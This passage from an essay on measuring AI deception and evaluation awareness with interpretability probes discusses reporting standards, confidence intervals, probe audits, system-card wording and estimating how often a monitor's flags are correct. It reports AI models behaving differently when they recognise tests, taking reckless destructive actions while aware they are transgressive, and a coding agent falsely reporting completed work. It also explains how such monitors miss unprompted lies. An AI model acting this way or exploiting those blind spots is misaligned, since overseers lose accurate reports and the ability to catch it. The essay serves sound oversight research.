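| Power | The interval excludes every effect large enough to matter | Not informative on its own | The interval includes effects that would matter |
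| Repeated readings | Averaging independent readings leaves the score low | Averaging raises the score substantially | No repeats, or repeats that share the same errors |
| Other probe types | Several types with enough training data also score low | Another type scores much higher on new data and above its floor | Too little data to train the alternatives |
| Intervention | A method that works on a known signal has no effect here | Changing the property's representation alters behaviour, and random changes do not | No effect, and no evidence that the method could have had one |

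## What a published claim should report

Readers can weigh the evidence in that table only if researchers publish it. Several groups have proposed what researchers should report when they make a claim about a model's internals. Most wrote their proposals for circuits, the sub-networks that researchers believe produce a behaviour, but the proposals also apply to probes with small changes. Following any one of them would have exposed some, but not all, of the errors in the earlier cases.

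### Wording that goes further than the evidence

*Position*, a February 2026 paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues on causal claims in interpretability, compares the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods used to support them. It rates both on three levels. The lowest is association, such as the claim that a probe can predict refusals from activations. The next is intervention, a claim that changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. The highest is counterfactual, a claim that a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt. A probe's score alone supports only claims of association.

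Of the 185 claims that could be rated, 53.5% (95% interval 44% to 63%) used wording from a higher level than the method supported. The problem was worse for purely observational methods such as probes, where 23 of 36 claims used wording from the highest level.

The audit also had measurement error. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main ratings under human supervision, and seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then rated every claim again. Their agreement on claim wording, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.56, below the 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance as their standard. Alpha for the raters' confidence was only 0.11. The share of claims that went too far fell to 47.0% when the researchers stopped counting conventional phrases such as "the circuit", and to 41.9% when Claude Opus 4.5 repeated the ratings with a fixed prompt. The 41.9%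 lies outside the published interval, which reflects the choice of papers but not the choice of rater.

The audit's results may depend heavily on the word "encodes". The raters had to treat it as a counterfactual claim, but the same paper's checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as an association. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that authors often use the word to mean only that a probe can decode something, and they warn against reading the audit as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

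The checklist is useful whatever the true percentage is. Authors who follow it state the exact quantity they measured, the explanations they have not ruled out, the settings they varied, and the models and data the result applies to. For example, an author might write that a linear probe separates instructed lies from honest answers in a particular model, rather than that the model represents deceptive intent.

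### Comparing a result with a system that cannot produce it

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results from language models. For example, a probe predicted better than chance whether a film review was positive, using the activations of a network with random weights.

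The paper recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives, such as a network with random weights, a partly trained network or shuffled labels. Authors should also state what they want to explain, which kinds of explanation they considered, how much error the best one leaves, and whether others fit equally well.

A network with random weights still carries information about the words in its prompt, so a probe that only detects phrases like "I do not know" would score well on it too. The comparison would therefore reveal that shortcut, but not one that depends on what the model learned in training, such as detecting whether an answer obeys the prompt. The alternative also has to suit the method. Random rotations of the activations, which are on the paper's list, work only for testing a direction fixed beforehand, because a linear probe refitted after a rotation gets essentially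 the same score.

### Stability under resampling

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when the data change. They resampled each dataset 100 times, repeated the circuit search each time, and compared every pair of circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.561. They suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap exceeds a tentative threshold of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They also want researchers to vary the method's settings, which in one case reduced the overlap with a typical circuit to 0.071.

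The equivalent for a probe is to refit it on resampled training data and compare the directions. This reveals only the instability that comes from whatever the researcher resamples. Noël's evaluation-awareness directions changed greatly with the framing, but they would easily pass this check if the researcher resampled only the items.

*Criterion M1 — Reliability*, part of the Mechanistic Validity project, limits the 95% interval for a score such as an AUROC to a width of 0.05, and the standard deviation over at least three seeds to 0.02. Researchers should also compare results across several sets of prompts and several stages of the model's training. A result with no estimate of its variability fails the criterion.

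The recommended calculation can make the interval too narrow. It uses 100 random subsamples, each containing 80% of the data. If the researcher draws each subsample without replacement, any two share most of their cases, and their scores vary only about half as much as scores from fresh samples would. For an AUROC of 0.97 from 50 lies and 50 honest answers, the usual symmetric interval is 0.07 wide and fails the criterion, but the subsamples would give a width of about 0.035, which passes. Also, with only three seeds, normally distributed scores with a true standard deviation of 0.04, twice the limit, would still pass 22% of the time.

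### Intervals that survive early stopping

Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when the evidence looks strong enough. An ordinary 95% interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so when researchers stop this way, it misses the true value more than 5% of the time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals calculated after every test, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. This guarantee holds whenever the researcher stops.

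In the simplest version, each test gives a score between 0 and 1, and the interval after n tests extends on either side of the average by

√(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

Each δₙ is the chance of error allowed at step n, and the δₙ add up to 0.05 over all n. After 2,000 tests the interval extends 0.070 each way, compared with 0.030 for the same kind of bound at a fixed sample size, because it must stay valid even if testing stops early.

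A second version removes most of this disadvantage when the scores vary little. For each possible value of the average, imagine a gambler who bets against it as the results arrive. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20. The interval excludes every value against which the gambler has reached that multiple. In tests of circuits in GPT-2 Small, this interval extended only about 0.005 in each direction after 2,000 tests. Showing that a circuit of 13 components recovered at least 90% of the model's normal behaviour took 102 tests with this version, compared with 1,875 with the simple one.

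Recall and false positive rates are averages of this kind, so the method applies to them directly. The method is harder to apply to an AUROC because its pairs share cases, but a researcher could match each new lie with a different honest answer and average over those pairs.

Asiaee also asks researchers to declare which inputs and interventions the average covers, because the result can depend heavily on them. A simplified image classifier agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each of its internal units had a 10% chance of being swapped between images, but only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee acknowledges that the method makes the estimate of a chosen quantity trustworthy but doesn't show that the quantity is the right one to estimate.

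### Auditing a finished probe

SIEVE, a software tool for checking finished probes, requires several kinds of evidence. The probe must beat simple text features on held-out data. Steering the model along the probe's direction must also change behaviour more than steering along random directions or at the wrong layer. If an experiment is missing, SIEVE returns a verdict of insufficient evidence rather than failure.

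SIEVE's main example is a probe for whether a model believes someone is monitoring it. Removing one tag from the prompt lowered the probe's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.50, while removing a random piece of text of the same length lowered it only to 0.88. SIEVE's developer concluded that the probe was detecting the tag rather than a belief.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because only the tag indicated which condition the model was in. Without it, a real belief about monitoring would have disappeared too, and even a perfect probe would have scored 0.50. A more informative test would convey the same fact in different words. If the probe still worked, it would be responding to more than the tag. SIEVE also cannot detect whether someone chose the probe's layer or threshold using the test data.

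### What laboratories state

Some system cards, the reports AI companies publish with new models, now include evidence from activations. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that when Claude Mythos 5 takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". "Indicate" is cautious, but "aware" is a stronger word than "represents".

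The summary of the Claude Sonnet 5 card is also cautiously worded. Anthropic writes that internal representations "appear largely able" to distinguish tests from real use, and describes the effects on behaviour so far as modest. A reader can't tell from "largely" whether a probe would have an AUROC of 0.75 or 0.95.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured this awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that the wording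 of Anthropic's card for the model leaves it unclear how common the awareness is, and that the card gives little or no estimate of how it changes behaviour.

The rise from 36% to 43% would need about 370 independent transcripts per model to be statistically significant. The rates also depend on the definition used. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of findings on the subject, reports about 29% for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. That figure counts transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected a choice, so the difference between 29% and 43% does not show a trend.

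Some system cards acknowledge systematic error. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reports that the model was less likely than its predecessor to mention being tested, but calls the result "confounded" because the model could often recognise tests without saying so. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. The same month, a revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. These cautions are reasonable, but readers cannot use them to calculate how far off a reported percentage might be.

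### How many flags are correct

A monitor's usefulness also depends on how common deception is, which AUROC and recall don't measure. Suppose an auditor runs a probe with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate on 20,000 transcripts, and one in 1,000 is deceptive. The probe flags 19 of the 20 deceptive transcripts and about 200 of the 19,980 honest ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct. If one transcript in ten were deceptive, 91% of the same probe's flags would be correct.

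Auditors usually know how many transcripts the probe flagged and want to know how many are deceptive. The flagged share combines correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

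If the probe flags 300 of the 20,000 transcripts, or 1.5%, the estimate is (0.015 − 0.01)/(0.95 − 0.01), or 0.53%. The table shows how the estimate changes with the assumed error rates.

| Recall | False positive rate | Estimated prevalence | Deceptive transcripts | Missed by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 0.53% | 106 | 5 |
| 30% | 1% | 1.7% | 345 | 241 |
| 95% | 1.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

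Lowering the recall to 30% hardly changes the number of correct flags, which stays a little over 100, but it adds more than 200 deceptive transcripts that nobody has seen. Such a drop is plausible if the auditor measured recall on instructed lies and the lies in use are unprompted. Raising the false positive rate by half a percentage point removes the evidence for any deception at all. (If the rate were higher still, the formula would give a negative prevalence, which analysts report as zero.)

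Sampling error alone could produce that half-point difference. If the auditor estimated the false positive rate from 20 flags in 2,000 honest transcripts, the 95% interval for that rate is 0.65% to 1.54%. After accounting for sampling error in all three rates, the auditor could put the prevalence anywhere from about zero to 1%, even if the test data perfectly resemble real use. Estimating the false positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 honest transcripts.

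The same correction applies to the 43% for Mythos 5.2. If the judge correctly gives 80% of the test-aware transcripts a score of 6 or more, and wrongly gives 10% of the others a score that high, the 36% for Opus 5.5 corresponds to a true prevalence of 37%. If Mythos 5.2 had the same true prevalence, an increase in the judge's false positive rate from 10% to 21% would account for the whole rise from 36% to 43%. A system card could address this by reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model.

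### A model report

Suppose a company has 20,000 transcripts from one month of its coding agent's use and wants to know how often the agent gives false reports of its work. All the numbers below are invented, and brackets show 95% intervals.

| Item | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| Claim | The probe detects false reports of completed work by this agent. The audit did not test for intent to mislead. |
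| Probe | Logistic regression on layer 40, averaged over the response. The team chose the layer and threshold on separate data and released the code, prompts and scores. |
| Labels | Two engineers checked each test case against the agent's logs and disagreed on 3%. |
| Ranking | AUROC of 0.997 for instructed false reports (0.992–0.999) and 0.90 for unprompted ones (0.82–0.95). A classifier that used only the text scored 0.74 on the unprompted ones. |
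| Other versions of the probe | With 12 wordings of the training instructions, the AUROC for unprompted false reports ranged from 0.79 to 0.93. |
| Recall | 95 of 100 instructed false reports (89%–98%) and 12 of 40 unprompted ones (18%–45%). |
| False positives | 20 of 2,000 true reports (0.65%–1.54%). |
| Flags | 300 of 20,000 transcripts, or 1.5% (1.3%–1.7%). |
| Prevalence from flags | 0.53% using the recall for instructed false reports, 1.7% using the recall for unprompted ones, and zero if the false positive rate is 1.5%. |
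| Manual check | Engineers confirmed 98 of the 300 flags. They also found 11 false reports in a random sample of 1,000 unflagged transcripts. |
| Prevalence from the manual check | 1.6% (1.1%–2.4%). |
| Scope | One version of the agent, on the company's own coding tasks. The result does not cover other models or other kinds of deception. |

The manual check is the most valuable part. The engineers found 11 false reports in a sample of 1,000 unflagged transcripts, which implies about 217 among all 19,700. Adding the 98 confirmed flags gives 315, or 1.6% of the total. This estimate doesn't depend on the recall measured in testing. By this estimate, the probe found only about a third of the false reports. If its recall had been 95%, the engineers would probably have found none in the sample. The estimate assumes that the engineers can recognise a false report, which is realistic where logs exist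 but much less so for a model's beliefs or motives.

The row on instruction wordings deserves similar attention, because Noël's calculations suggest that even nine framings may be far too few to rank models. If the company had found no false reports, it would also have to report the test's power and a positive control, as the table of verdicts requires.

### Objections

Some researchers will object that these checks take too much work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many of its checks need no retraining, that resampling can reuse stored activations, and that 20 random comparisons are enough for a p-value below 0.05. It also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. The reply is convincing for seeds, shuffled labels and bootstrap intervals, but less so for new test scenarios and manual labels, which take people's time. In the example, the engineers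 had to read 1,300 transcripts. A small research group could reasonably skip that work and claim only that its probe ranks the test cases well, but a company that cites a probe as evidence of safety should do it.

Another objection is that more numbers create false precision. A prevalence of 0.53% looks like a measurement, but two of its three inputs come from different data and may not apply. Limits such as 0.8 for overlap or 0.05 for interval width are only conventions, but people may apply them mechanically. Using fewer decimals helps a little, but it helps more to report the estimate under each plausible set of assumptions, so that readers see the 1.7% and the zero alongside the 0.53%.

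Intervals omit systematic error, which was larger than the random error in most of the cases here, as Apollo's threshold rule and the rerun of the claims audit both showed. Leaving out the interval would not reduce the systematic error, but researchers can add a second, wider range for the errors they can name. In the example, if recall could be anywhere from 30% to 95% and the false positive rate anywhere within its interval, the flags are consistent with a prevalence between zero and 2.9%. Neither range covers errors that nobody has thought of, so independent groups need the code and the scores.

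The most serious objection is that a monitor needs only a tested error rate. If a probe catches 95% of false reports and rarely raises false alarms, an engineer may not care whether it measures deception, guilt or unusual wording. Joshi and colleagues discuss a similar position held by Neel Nanda and others, who judge interpretability methods by their results on well-chosen practical tasks.

A probe could detect lies through a side effect of lying that has no influence on the answer, so a monitor should not have to pass SIEVE's steering test. A company that claims only an error rate also needs no theory of deceptive intent. However, an error rate measured on one dataset may not hold on another. The DolusChat probes, for example, did much worse on unprompted lies than their overall AUROC suggested. An engineer who doesn't know what a probe responds to can't predict which changes in the model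 or its users will break it, and so has to keep measuring the error rate by checking random samples of unflagged transcripts.
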